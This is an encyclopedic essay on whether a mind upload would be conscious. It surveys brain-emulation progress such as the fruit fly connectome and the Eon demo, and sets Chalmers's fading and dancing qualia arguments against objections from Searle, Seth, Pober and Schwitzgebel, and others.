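# Would an uploaded mind be conscious? The risk of an unconscious copy and how to decide under it

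## What uploading is and how it could fail

Mind uploading, or simply uploading, is any process that would move the functions of a person's brain into a computer. The resulting emulation of that brain is called an upload, and it may or may not be conscious or be the same person as the original. Uploading would rely on whole brain emulation, the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces the workings of one particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. No one has done this for a human or even a mouse. Supporters point out that an upload would not fall ill or die with a body, and could run much faster than neurons do.

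The hope assumes that an upload would be conscious, meaning that it would have subjective experiences such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a headache. If a digital computer can only model experience without having any, a person who uploads ceases to exist, and something that talks and acts like them carries on without experiencing anything. Philosophers call such a thing a zombie; a plainer term is unconscious copy. Some philosophers think an upload would almost certainly be conscious, while others think no digital computer could be. Susan Schneider and Nicholas Agar have written mainly about what to do while the question is unsettled. Schneider argues for waiting until someone knows the answer, and Agar argues that no healthy person should take the chance.

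### Three ways to upload a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three forms that the procedure might take.

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect. This destroys the brain. They then load the record into a computer model that also captures how neurons behave, and run it. Many people expect this form of uploading to come first, and scientists can already do the scanning for insects. To map the nervous system of a male fruit fly, a team that published in September 2026 cut it into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off a layer about a ten-thousandth of the width of a hair, and scanned again. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

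Gradual uploading would use tiny devices, which are entirely speculative, to transfer the functions of a working brain one neuron at a time. A device would attach itself to a neuron, record how the neuron responds to its inputs and which other neurons it connects to, and take over once it could imitate the neuron well enough. It might leave the neuron's receptors in place and send the processing to a computer by radio. It would then move to the next neuron, and so on until nothing biological did any of the work, without anyone ever switching the whole brain off.

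Nondestructive uploading makes the emulation while the original brain lives on. The same devices could in principle record neurons without replacing them, but it would be better to have a scanner that works from outside the skull, like functional MRI but precise enough to follow single neurons and synapses. In 2014, Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) covers non-invasive methods only briefly because they still cannot resolve individual neurons.

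How much a person could lose depends on the form of uploading. If a nondestructive upload turns out to have no experience, the original person has lost money but is still alive. With the destructive and gradual forms, only the upload remains.

### Will it be conscious, and will it be me?

Someone considering uploading wants to know whether they will survive. Chalmers splits this into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. The consciousness risk is the chance that the upload has no experience, and the identity risk is the chance that it has experience but is somebody else.

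Even if an upload is conscious, it may not be the person who was uploaded. Imagine a woman with a twin who matches her molecule for molecule. If she is conscious, so is the twin, and in just the same way. But if someone kills her and spares the twin, she is still dead. An upload of her could likewise have a rich inner life and still be a new person who starts out with her memories.

Even if an upload counts as the same person, it might not be conscious. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as long as the living organism does, and an organism can live on in an irreversible coma with no experience at all. Others hold that a person survives if her memories and character carry over in the right way, and on a broad enough reading of that test, an unconscious upload could count as her. Chalmers thinks such an upload would arguably not be a continuation of the person in any sense, and at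 best would be a "zombified existence" of greatly diminished value. For the person deciding whether to upload, that would be little better than death. The harder puzzles about identity, such as what to say when the original and the upload both exist, come up again with gradual replacement.

### Storms, computers and copies that say they are conscious

Simulating a property means modeling it, while instantiating a property means actually having it. A computer can simulate a storm in detail without anything getting wet. But simulating some properties also instantiates them. A laptop that emulates an old games console really runs the game, and a simulated computer really computes.

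According to Chalmers, wetness depends on what a thing is made of, but being a computer depends only on the pattern of causes among its parts, so anything that reproduces the pattern is also a computer. A perfect upload would be a functional isomorph of the original brain, meaning a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the brain's parts, whatever they are made of. The dispute is over whether consciousness depends on what a thing is made of, as wetness does, or only on the pattern of causes, as being a computer does. Functionalists think the right causal organisation is enough, so they expect the upload to be conscious. On the biological view, consciousness needs features of living tissue that a digital computer lacks.

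The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Gizmodo that it is "a category error" to infer experience from the simulation of a conscious system, and his colleague Anil Seth has compared such a simulation to that of a rainstorm, which makes nothing wet. Simulating a thing therefore doesn't guarantee producing it. But a simulated computer does compute, so the comparison can't establish that consciousness is like rain rather than computation.

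Brain scientists and philosophers use the word "simulation" differently, which causes much confusion. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An emulation could still be a simulation in the philosophers' sense, because it could faithfully model every cause in the brain without having any experience.

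Suppose, then, that the engineers succeed completely. Each part of the upload responds to its inputs as the matching part of the brain did, so the whole answers questions as the person did. Ask whether it is conscious and it will say yes, and if pressed it will describe the colour of the sky. It would not be lying. A liar has some inner state that represents the truth, and the copied organisation contains no such state, just the chain of causes that used to make the person say yes. (Whether a thing without experience can strictly be sincere is debatable, but nothing in its workings would mark it as insincere.)

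If the scan missed half the synapses, or if neurons do something that no computation can reproduce, the upload would behave oddly and its friends would notice. But they would not notice the failure if the copy behaved normally and was unconscious, and the original person would no longer exist to report it. Inspecting the machinery would not help either. Chalmers argues that an observer with complete knowledge of a system's physical structure may know everything about its behaviour and still not know whether there is anything it is like to be that system, and no one has a "consciousness meter" to settle the matter directly.

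### How far brain emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues assess the engineering in three parts: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model that runs. They explicitly leave consciousness out of their report.

Recording neural activity lags furthest behind. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The nearest attempts cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Most such recordings are too slow to catch single spikes. Complete wiring maps, called connectomes, exist for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest dense reconstruction for the mouse is a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest for humans is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of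 its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

The mouse is the next big target, and the estimated cost of mapping its brain has fallen a long way. The research foundation Wellcome published a plan for a complete mouse connectome in 2023. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, the plan estimated $200–300 million for imaging, a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and up to 17 years of work. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading, which means correcting the places where software has merged two neurons or lost track of one, would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

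Schons now projects that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about $100 million and take five years, and he credits three advances. Researchers can use a polymer to swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets ordinary light microscopes follow the connections. The nonprofit E11 Bio has developed protein barcodes that light up each neuron in its own colour. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google, automates much of the tracing and proofreading. The saving is plausible, since E11 Bio (2024) estimates that proofreading made up more than 95 percent of the old cost. But E11 Bio has an interest in that estimate because it developed the barcodes, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

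A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Computers can already run a model with that many neurons. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120th of real speed, but they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show it. Schons thinks it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, and the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute with a scientist among the report's authors, says this is "likely a few decades away". In September 2026 *A connectomics milestone*, by the Google researchers Januszewski and Jain (2026), still described modelling the human brain as out of reach. It announced the largest wiring map so far, that of the male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons.

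Nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. Glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits might all matter. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as an experimental question, to be answered by leaving out a detail and checking whether the model still predicts neural activity and behaviour. This is a sensible way to find out what behaviour depends on, but if experience depended on something that made no difference to either prediction, a model without it would still pass the test.

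### The fruit fly of 2026

Michael Andregg (2026) announced on 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, that his company, Eon Systems of San Francisco, had made "a real uploaded animal". A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating banana beside a flickering model of its brain. Andregg put the fly's behaviour accuracy at 91 percent but did not explain in the announcement how Eon had measured it.

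The brain model came from earlier, well-regarded work by Shiu and colleagues, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They took the connectome of a female fly and had each neuron follow a very simple rule, in which it adds up its input, lets some of it leak away, fires on reaching a threshold, and resets. The connectome showed which neurons connect and at how many points, but much of the rest was assumed, as *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains. Software guessed from the images which chemical each synapse uses, and every neuron got the same threshold and time constants because no one can measure them cell by cell. Even so, when the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis.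 They tested predictions of this kind on live flies, and a fair number held up.

Eon joined this model to an existing virtual body. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described how the two interact. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activates sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies move the legs, and the movement changes what the fly senses next. The company called the visual system's activity "decorative". The simulated fly had no learning, no hunger and almost no hormonal state.

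So the brain model chose among a few behaviors and the body carried them out. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body, and after training it walked like a fly. They used deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, whereas Eon's post describes imitation, but in both cases lifelike walking is very weak evidence that the brain model is right. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Philip Shiu, lead author of the 2024 model and now Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded this. He said Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would rather have called it an embodied model.

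The male fly's connectome has since filled one gap by including the nerve cord that relays commands to the legs. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement and that no one had uploaded a fly. He added that virtual fly brains are not conscious, whereas Andregg had written that nobody knows what his own fly's experience is. The argument about whether the fly was an upload depended on facts anyone could check, namely which neurons drove the legs and what happened with a different brain in their place, but no comparable check exists for the disagreement about its experience.

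## The case that an upload would be conscious

Many people cannot see how a computer could have an experience, but functionalists reply that nobody can see how a brain does either. Chalmers admits that he has no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, or how a system of neurons could be, and says "the gap is just as wide in both cases". Since neurons do produce experience, he thinks the sensible starting assumption is that chips can too, unless someone can point to a difference that would explain why they don't.

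Opponents of functionalism often appeal to systems that could carry out the functions of a brain but seem absurd to call conscious. Ned Block's example was the population of China, suitably organised, and John Searle's was a set of water pipes. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) answers that a hundred billion neurons don't look like a promising source of feelings either, yet they produce them, so a sense of absurdity is a bad guide to whether a system is conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) This removes a reason to doubt that an upload would be conscious, but it doesn't give a reason to believe that it would be. For that, Chalmers relies on a thought experiment in which chips gradually replace neurons.

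### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. Chalmers claims that two systems have the same experiences if they are in matching states and share this organisation in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. He requires matching states because a sleeping twin does not share her waking sister's experiences. He thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain, though the description would also have to include glial cells if they turn out to matter.

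Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon system could share his organisation but feel nothing. He calls this system Robot and imagines being turned into it by replacing his neurons with chips one at a time, as in gradual uploading, but with each chip sitting where its neuron was. Each chip receives the electrical and chemical signals its neuron would have received, and releases the pulses and chemicals the neuron would have released. Neighbouring chips can exchange digital signals directly, so chemical signals are needed only where the silicon meets the remaining neurons.

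Each chip does what its neuron did, so the person behaves at every step just as he would have without the surgery. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. If he says at the start that the colours are vivid, then so does every system in the series, including Robot. But if Robot feels nothing, the experience must have either vanished at a single step or faded over many.

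Sudden disappearance would mean that a single neuron made the difference between experiencing a packed stadium and experiencing nothing. An experimenter could make the whole experience vanish and return by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Any threshold, whether 25 percent of the neurons replaced or 50, seems arbitrary. Calling that neuron special doesn't help, because it could be replaced in smaller and smaller pieces until a few molecules made all the difference. Chalmers argues that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this. Even in chaotic systems, where a small cause can have a huge effect, the effect passes through values in between.

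So perhaps experience fades. Chalmers asks what it would be like to be Joe, who is about halfway along the series. Joe might see pale pink where the uniforms are bright red, hear a distant rumble instead of a roar, and feel only a very mild headache. Yet he exclaims at the colours and complains about the noise. He also judges that the colours are vivid, at least if judging is something his brain does, so he isn't pretending. Joe is rational, conscious and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and has no way of finding out.

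Chalmers thinks this is very implausible, because experience does not fade like that in any case we know. When people fall asleep, their thinking and reactions dim along with their experience, and they don't insist that they are wide awake. A dog's experience of colour is presumably poorer than a human's, but dogs are also worse at telling colours apart. Joe, however, can still distinguish every shade he could before.

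In Searle's version of the fading, the patient goes blind as the silicon spreads, hears his own voice say that it sees a red object, and wants to cry out but can't. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to this horror. A new thought such as "I'm going blind" requires some change in what the brain is doing, but the remaining neurons and the chips are together doing exactly what the original neurons would have done. This seems right, because if the patient could form the thought, he would no longer be a functional isomorph of his former self. But the argument offers little reassurance to anyone planning to upload, because if experience did fade, the person losing it would be unable to object.

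If experience neither vanishes suddenly nor fades, it stays throughout, and Robot is conscious. Chalmers does not assume that small changes never add up, which is the mistake in removing grains from a heap of sand one by one and concluding that the last grain is still a heap. He allows that there could be a continuum between experience and none, but objects to what the intermediate cases would have to be like. The argument has been influential beyond philosophy of mind. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, includes it among the reasons to think digital minds are possible.

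An upload that has experiences might still see blue where the original person saw red. The fading qualia argument can't rule this out, because someone whose colours have shifted needn't be wrong about how vivid or varied they are. Chalmers therefore adds the dancing qualia argument. Suppose that he sees red and his silicon isomorph sees blue, and divide the series of systems between them into ten steps. Ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between red and blue, so somewhere two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their brain. Chalmers then imagines having the silicon version of that tenth installed in his own head as a backup circuit, with a switch. Each flick of the switch would turn the apple on his desk from red to blue or back again in his experience, but he would notice nothing even while staring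 at it, because his organisation is the same either way. He finds this even harder to believe than Joe's fading qualia. He also points out that the molecules in everyone's brain change constantly without affecting what the brain does, so if the material alone could alter experience, everyone's colours might already be switching unnoticed. He concludes that an isomorph would be conscious and have the same kind of experience as the original.

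### Could a chip stand in for a neuron?

Chalmers assumes that functional isomorphs are possible. If neurons do something that no computer can reproduce, no digital isomorph of a brain can exist. He points out that his principle would still hold, because it concerns only systems that share an organisation. But it would then be useless to someone considering an upload, who wants to know about the machine that engineers can build.

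One version of this worry comes from Selmer Bringsjord, who holds that human minds can do things that no ordinary computer can. In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on his work, Chalmers sees little reason to believe this. He adds that if nature does contain noncomputable processes, engineers might exploit them in an artificial system. That may be so, but the system would not be a program running on a digital computer, which is what most people mean by an upload.

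The biology of neurons is more of a problem. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a philosophy paper of May 2026, Pober and Schwitzgebel draw on Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block to argue that the replacement argument fails because of this biology. The timing of a neuron's signals depends on the lengths of its branches, and small differences in timing can have large effects later. Its membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow matters, and many changes build up inside a neuron long before they affect its firing. A replacement that reproduced all of this would probably have to be another biological neuron. Pober and Schwitzgebel make this case even though they believe that consciousness can arise in other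 materials.

Chalmers had already answered similar objections in his reply. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield had stressed that neurons constantly adapt. Chalmers said that a simulation could include the chemistry behind the adaptation, which would take more detail but nothing different in kind. Arkady Plotnitsky had doubted that anyone could copy a person exactly. Chalmers said that an upload only has to match the brain to within something like its normal background noise. The upload would then do things the person might have done, even if not exactly what the person would have done.

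These are good answers for someone who wants to run a whole brain on a computer, because the computer can represent nitric oxide with numbers. They help less with the replacement argument, which depends on people who are part silicon and part neuron. In those people, a chip must release real gas next to real cells, at the right moment and in the right amount. Chalmers's older answer was that a practical obstacle, such as a lack of room for the chip, doesn't matter in a thought experiment. But Pober and Schwitzgebel think the laws of nature probably rule the chips out.

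Most of the reasoning would still hold if the chips were only approximately right. Joe would be no less rational with slightly imprecise chips than with noisy neurons, and his mistakes about his own experience would be just as strange. But an approximate copy leaves out some detail, and anyone who thinks experience depends on that detail can say that the copy lacks experience because its organisation is different. Chalmers's principle doesn't rule this out.

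### Could someone lose experience without noticing?

Some people with brain damage are blind and insist that they can see. Agar compares gradual uploading with Alzheimer's disease, in which people can lose their abilities bit by bit without being aware of it. Perhaps replacing parts of the brain with chips could also cause a loss that the person doesn't notice.

Chalmers replies that patients who deny their blindness have impaired reasoning. They make up explanations and resist evidence, whereas Joe is as sensible as anyone. The same reply works fairly well against the comparison with Alzheimer's disease, which damages the abilities a person needs to notice the damage. Relatives and doctors can usually see that something is wrong, but nobody could see anything wrong with Joe. So the medical cases show that people can be badly mistaken about their own minds, but not that someone whose brain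 functions normally could be.

However, Joe's brain functions normally only in the sense that its parts play the right causal roles, and on the biological view that may not be enough. Perhaps judging one's experience correctly requires something besides producing the right judgement, and the chips have damaged it. All the evidence that rational people are mostly right about their experience comes from people with entirely biological brains. Applying it to Joe assumes that the brain's material doesn't affect self-knowledge, and someone who thinks the material affects experience has no obvious reason to accept that. Schwitzgebel also rejects the argument in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), and he and Pober think it reasonable to doubt what people report halfway through the replacement.

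Mogensen, in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the argument perhaps the strongest for the view that a conscious system need not be made of any particular material, but he thinks two assumptions are enough to resist it. One is that consciousness has vague boundaries, so some systems are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. The other is that the brain activity behind consciousness has a certain holistic structure. If experience depends on a whole pattern of activity, it need not fade gradually as neurons are replaced. The person might have rich experience up to some stage, then enter a period in which it is unclear whether they have any experience, and finally have none. At no stage would they be clearly conscious yet wrong about everything they experience, as Joe is, and no single neuron would mark the boundary. Both assumptions are open to dispute, but neither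 is outlandish, and vague boundaries are common in biology.

This is the weakest point in the argument. Much of Joe's strangeness comes from expecting a half-silicon person to know his own mind as well as other people know theirs.

### Is "implausible" good enough?

Chalmers has never claimed to have a proof. In 1995 he wrote that an opponent could go on believing in unconscious isomorphs, but that this position had bigger drawbacks than one might have expected. Replying to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he called his reasons "nonconclusive" and compared them with our reasons for thinking that other people are conscious. He also said that the argument doesn't explain experience. At most it shows that if a brain made of neurons is conscious, its functional isomorph made of chips is too.

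Comparing uploads with other people makes the case for uploads look slightly stronger than it is. A person can reason that her neighbours are conscious because they behave as she does and have the same kind of brain, with the same evolutionary history. For an upload, the only evidence is its behaviour and its organisation.

A philosopher can reasonably prefer the theory with the least bizarre consequences, but someone deciding whether to give up her brain also needs to know how likely the bizarre consequences are. Suppose, for illustration, that she is 90 percent sure of Chalmers's principle that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, and 90 percent sure that her upload would have that organisation. On this argument alone, she should be only about 81 percent sure that the upload would be conscious, which is less than her confidence in the principle.

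Chalmers expects partial uploads to convince most people that uploads are conscious. He thinks that once people have friends and relatives with some silicon in their heads who behave as they always did, the idea that these people are zombies will seem no more plausible than the idea that people of another ethnicity are zombies. He is probably right about what people will believe. But the friends and relatives would behave the same way if their experience had faded, so the growing conviction would not be evidence that they are conscious. Chalmers grants that it would still be logically possible that the process was turning everyone into zombies.

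### Consciousness elsewhere in the universe

Other arguments start from the likely number of minds in the universe, not from how one brain works. Chalmers argues that machines will eventually design ever more intelligent machines. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2013) objects that, by the same reasoning, this should have happened already. As Chalmers reports the objection, we would then probably be simulated beings, and our superintelligent creators would be likely to destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers replies that such creators would probably run millions of simulations at once and collect the statistics at the end, and that simulations nobody watches would pose little danger to them. Neither the objection nor the reply addresses whether uploads are conscious. But the conclusion that we are probably simulated makes sense only if simulated people have experiences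 like ours, so anyone who draws it already accepts much of functionalism.

Pober and Schwitzgebel's own argument does address whether consciousness needs our biology. They call it Copernican, after the idea that the Earth has no privileged place in the cosmos, and it has three premises:

1. The universe has contained, or will contain, at least a thousand species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so this requires only one such species per billion galaxies. In one survey of scientists, the median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy.

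2. These species do not all have the same chemistry. In clouds of sulphuric acid like those on Venus, for instance, silicon forms a far wider range of stable compounds than it does in water, so life there might use it alongside carbon in ways that life on Earth does not.

3. Some of the species with a different chemistry are conscious. If only 2 percent of such sophisticated species had experiences, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. Pober and Schwitzgebel suppose that at least 20 percent do, which makes at least 200 species, and they see no reason why all 200 should happen to have our chemistry.

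The third premise is the most open to doubt. Pober and Schwitzgebel treat it as a default that evidence could overturn, and a sceptic can add that only conscious beings can feel lucky about being conscious, so our luck may not need explaining. Still, it would be odd if experience required exactly the molecules that life on Earth happens to use, and the argument makes a strong version of the biological view look parochial.

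The Copernican argument has much less bearing on computers. The silicon in those alien clouds would be part of a living chemistry, not a microchip. Schwitzgebel (2026), announcing the paper, calls the extension to computer chips "a complicated and uncertain issue", and he and his co-author, Pober, disagree about it. Pober thinks people should assume a material cannot support consciousness until they have a reason to think it can, and that the Copernican argument provides no such reason for present-day chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't require our own biology, there is no good reason to exclude chips, provided they can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

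The Copernican argument also supports only the conclusion that some kind of experience can arise in some other material, while someone who wants to upload wants experience like the one she has now. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that humanlike consciousness might depend on details that only neurons like ours can provide. An upload without those details could have a very alien inner life or none at all.

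In a companion paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober do not extend the Copernican default to machines designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. A language model trained on someone's diary fits that description well. An emulation fits it less well, because its makers copy the processes inside the head, and its talk about experience results from those processes.

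### What Chalmers would do

Chalmers writes that if he had to choose between uploading and staying in an increasingly slow biological body, he would be happy to upload, as long as he could do it gradually. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind and reasonably confident that he would survive it. He would hesitate before destructive uploading, though he leans towards thinking he would survive that too.

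He hesitates because he doubts whether the upload would be him. By his argument, a perfect upload would be conscious however engineers made it, because it would have the same organisation. He also warns that gradual uploading, the only form he would be happy to choose, may not arrive in his lifetime.

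## The case that an upload would only simulate consciousness

Chalmers's case depends on the claim that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. People reject this claim for several reasons. John Searle thought that running a program could never produce understanding, whatever machine ran it. Anil Seth and others think that only living things have experiences. Supporters of integrated information theory think a lifeless silicon brain could be conscious, but only if its physical parts affected one another in the right way, which they don't in an ordinary computer. All of them expect an emulation on an ordinary computer to have no experience, but they disagree about most other things an engineer might build.

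### The Chinese Room

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him notes in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply that the rules prescribe, and passes it back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, yet the man understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer does no more than this man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

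*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2026) sets out Searle's argument in three premises: programs only manipulate symbols by rule, this is not enough to give the symbols meaning, and understanding requires meaning. Searle used "understanding" to mean consciously grasping what a sentence means, so his argument is about experience as well as language.

The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, might understand Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker does even though none of her neurons does. Searle answered that a rulebook and some paper can't supply understanding that the man lacks. He then supposed that the man memorises all the rules and works in his head, so that the whole system is inside him, and argued that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese.

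But carrying out a program in your head doesn't mean you share any understanding the program produces. The man might be emulating a Chinese speaker the way a laptop emulates an old games console. Loginov and colleagues make a similar point with a woman whose neurotransmitters have stopped working, so a tiny demon runs between her neurons and delivers every signal by hand. She would presumably still understand Chinese, and it would be odd to decide whether she does by asking the demon if it understands Chinese.

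They suggest Searle could reply that the woman still sees, acts and remembers, while the man in the room handles only slips of paper. This reply wouldn't count against an upload with a body and senses. Searle could hardly have used it anyway, because he thought connecting a camera to the room would only give the man more symbols.

Searle also considered a program that copies a Chinese speaker's brain synapse by synapse, which is very close to an upload. He imagined the man opening and closing valves on water pipes laid out like the synapses, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. Chalmers's point that neurons look no more promising applies here too.

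Chalmers objects instead that Searle confuses a program with the physical process of running it. A cake can be crumbly even though its recipe is not. Loginov and colleagues think this objection doesn't apply to Searle's argument, because the man in the room does carry out the program. They are right that he does, but carrying out a program is a physical process with its own causes and effects, and it isn't clear that this process only manipulates symbols.

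Agar draws on Searle's Chinese Room in his case against uploading. The thought experiment shows that a person can follow rules for using symbols without understanding them, but it doesn't follow that nothing in the whole system understands. Assuming that symbols can never acquire meaning from the way a system uses them would come close to assuming what Searle set out to prove.

### Only living things

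Searle called his view biological naturalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) uses the name for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He gives reasons to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness and offers a theory of why life might matter.

In Seth's theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. A person experiences the content of those predictions. Many of them are about the state of the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and their main purpose is to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experiences present objects in space.

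Each cell also keeps itself alive by continually rebuilding its own parts and the membrane around it, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A computer doesn't do this. Seth connects cells to perception through the free energy principle, a disputed theory that living things persist by minimizing the mismatch between what they expect to sense and what they do sense. He suggests that metabolism and perception are, in some physical sense, the same process. If so, experience depends on the chemistry of living matter.

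A functionalist can accept much of this. If experience consists of predictions about a body, an emulation with a simulated body would make the same predictions. Seth has to add that the predictions produce experience only in something that is really keeping itself alive, and this is the least supported part of his theory. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth also points out that every known conscious being is alive, but every one is also made of carbon compounds, and he doesn't think carbon is necessary.

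In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth supports his doubts about computation with research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels on neurons that apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. A chip that replaced such a neuron perfectly would need a metabolism too. This adds to the biological objections to the replacement argument, but a computer model of the whole brain could simulate the waste.

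Seth replies that a model of metabolism doesn't metabolise anything. He also thinks people who hope to upload into extremely detailed emulations contradict themselves. If a crude network of simplified neurons isn't enough, he argues, this suggests that something besides computation matters, and then a person is no more likely to exist in the emulation than hail is to fall inside a computer that simulates weather. This doesn't follow, because an emulation might need a great deal of detail just to reproduce a complicated computation. Deleting half the lines of a large program would also make it fail, even though everything the program does is computation.

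Some functionalists add that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth objects that this assumes simulated people can feel, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but the hailstorm comparison has the same fault, because it assumes that simulating experience, like simulating hail, doesn't produce the real thing.

Seth also argues that experience flows in time, whereas an algorithm is the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart. Loginov and colleagues describe a relevant case, in which the inhabitants of a crowded planet act out, neuron by neuron, a few seconds in the life of David Hume as he drinks claret and thinks about induction. Each inhabitant performs at most one action a day, so the process takes years. It is hard to believe that the taste of claret arises somewhere on the planet. A functionalist can reply that the experience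 would be slow but wouldn't seem slow from the inside, since every thought and memory would slow down equally. Loginov and colleagues regard such cases as appeals to intuition that refute nothing. Still, an uploader who expects an emulation to be conscious at normal speed has to accept that it would also be conscious when running a thousand times too slowly, because it would be the same program.

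Seth also argues from within the computational view. Ordinary software can move between machines because the hardware uses energy to keep every 1 a 1. Brains use very little energy, so if they compute at all, they probably do it in a way that can't be separated from their own tissue. Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the program dies with the hardware. Brains may well work this way, but that doesn't show that a less efficient machine couldn't achieve the same result, unless consciousness depends on computing in the brain's own way. Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, thinks consciousness depends on the particular physical system, and draws a dilemma from this. If the upload isn't conscious, its survival is worthless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to the upload, not to the person who hoped to survive.

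Even a functionalist can expect digital uploads to fail. Gualtiero Piccinini, whose work Seth draws on, takes seriously the possibility that consciousness depends on brain functions that aren't all computational. Possible examples of non-computational functions involve continuous electromagnetic fields and the exact timing of signals. In *The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021), he finds it implausible that anyone could build realistic simulations of human brains or that such simulations would have minds like ours.

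Seth describes biological naturalism as a minority view and says his case may be "wrong altogether". He also thinks that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

### Pigliucci's answer to Chalmers

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied directly to Chalmers in *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* (2014). John Danaher, who reviewed the exchange for IEET, a technology ethics institute, finds four arguments in Pigliucci's reply against the claim that uploads would be conscious.

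Pigliucci first cites Jerry Fodor, one of the founders of the computational theory of mind, who came to think that the theory covers only specialised mental processes, not "global" ones such as consciousness. Danaher objects that Pigliucci gives Fodor's conclusion without his reasons, and points out that others, including Steven Pinker, have disputed it.

Pigliucci also objects when people use the Church–Turing thesis to argue that a computer can do anything a brain can. The thesis is only that a computer can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically, step by step, and the brain may not be limited to such procedures. Danaher replies that "computation" can have a broader meaning that covers any mechanism for representing and processing information. This would leave room for conscious machines of some kind, but uploading to a digital computer requires computation in the narrower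 sense. Pigliucci is right that the thesis doesn't guarantee that uploading would work, but this isn't evidence that it would fail.

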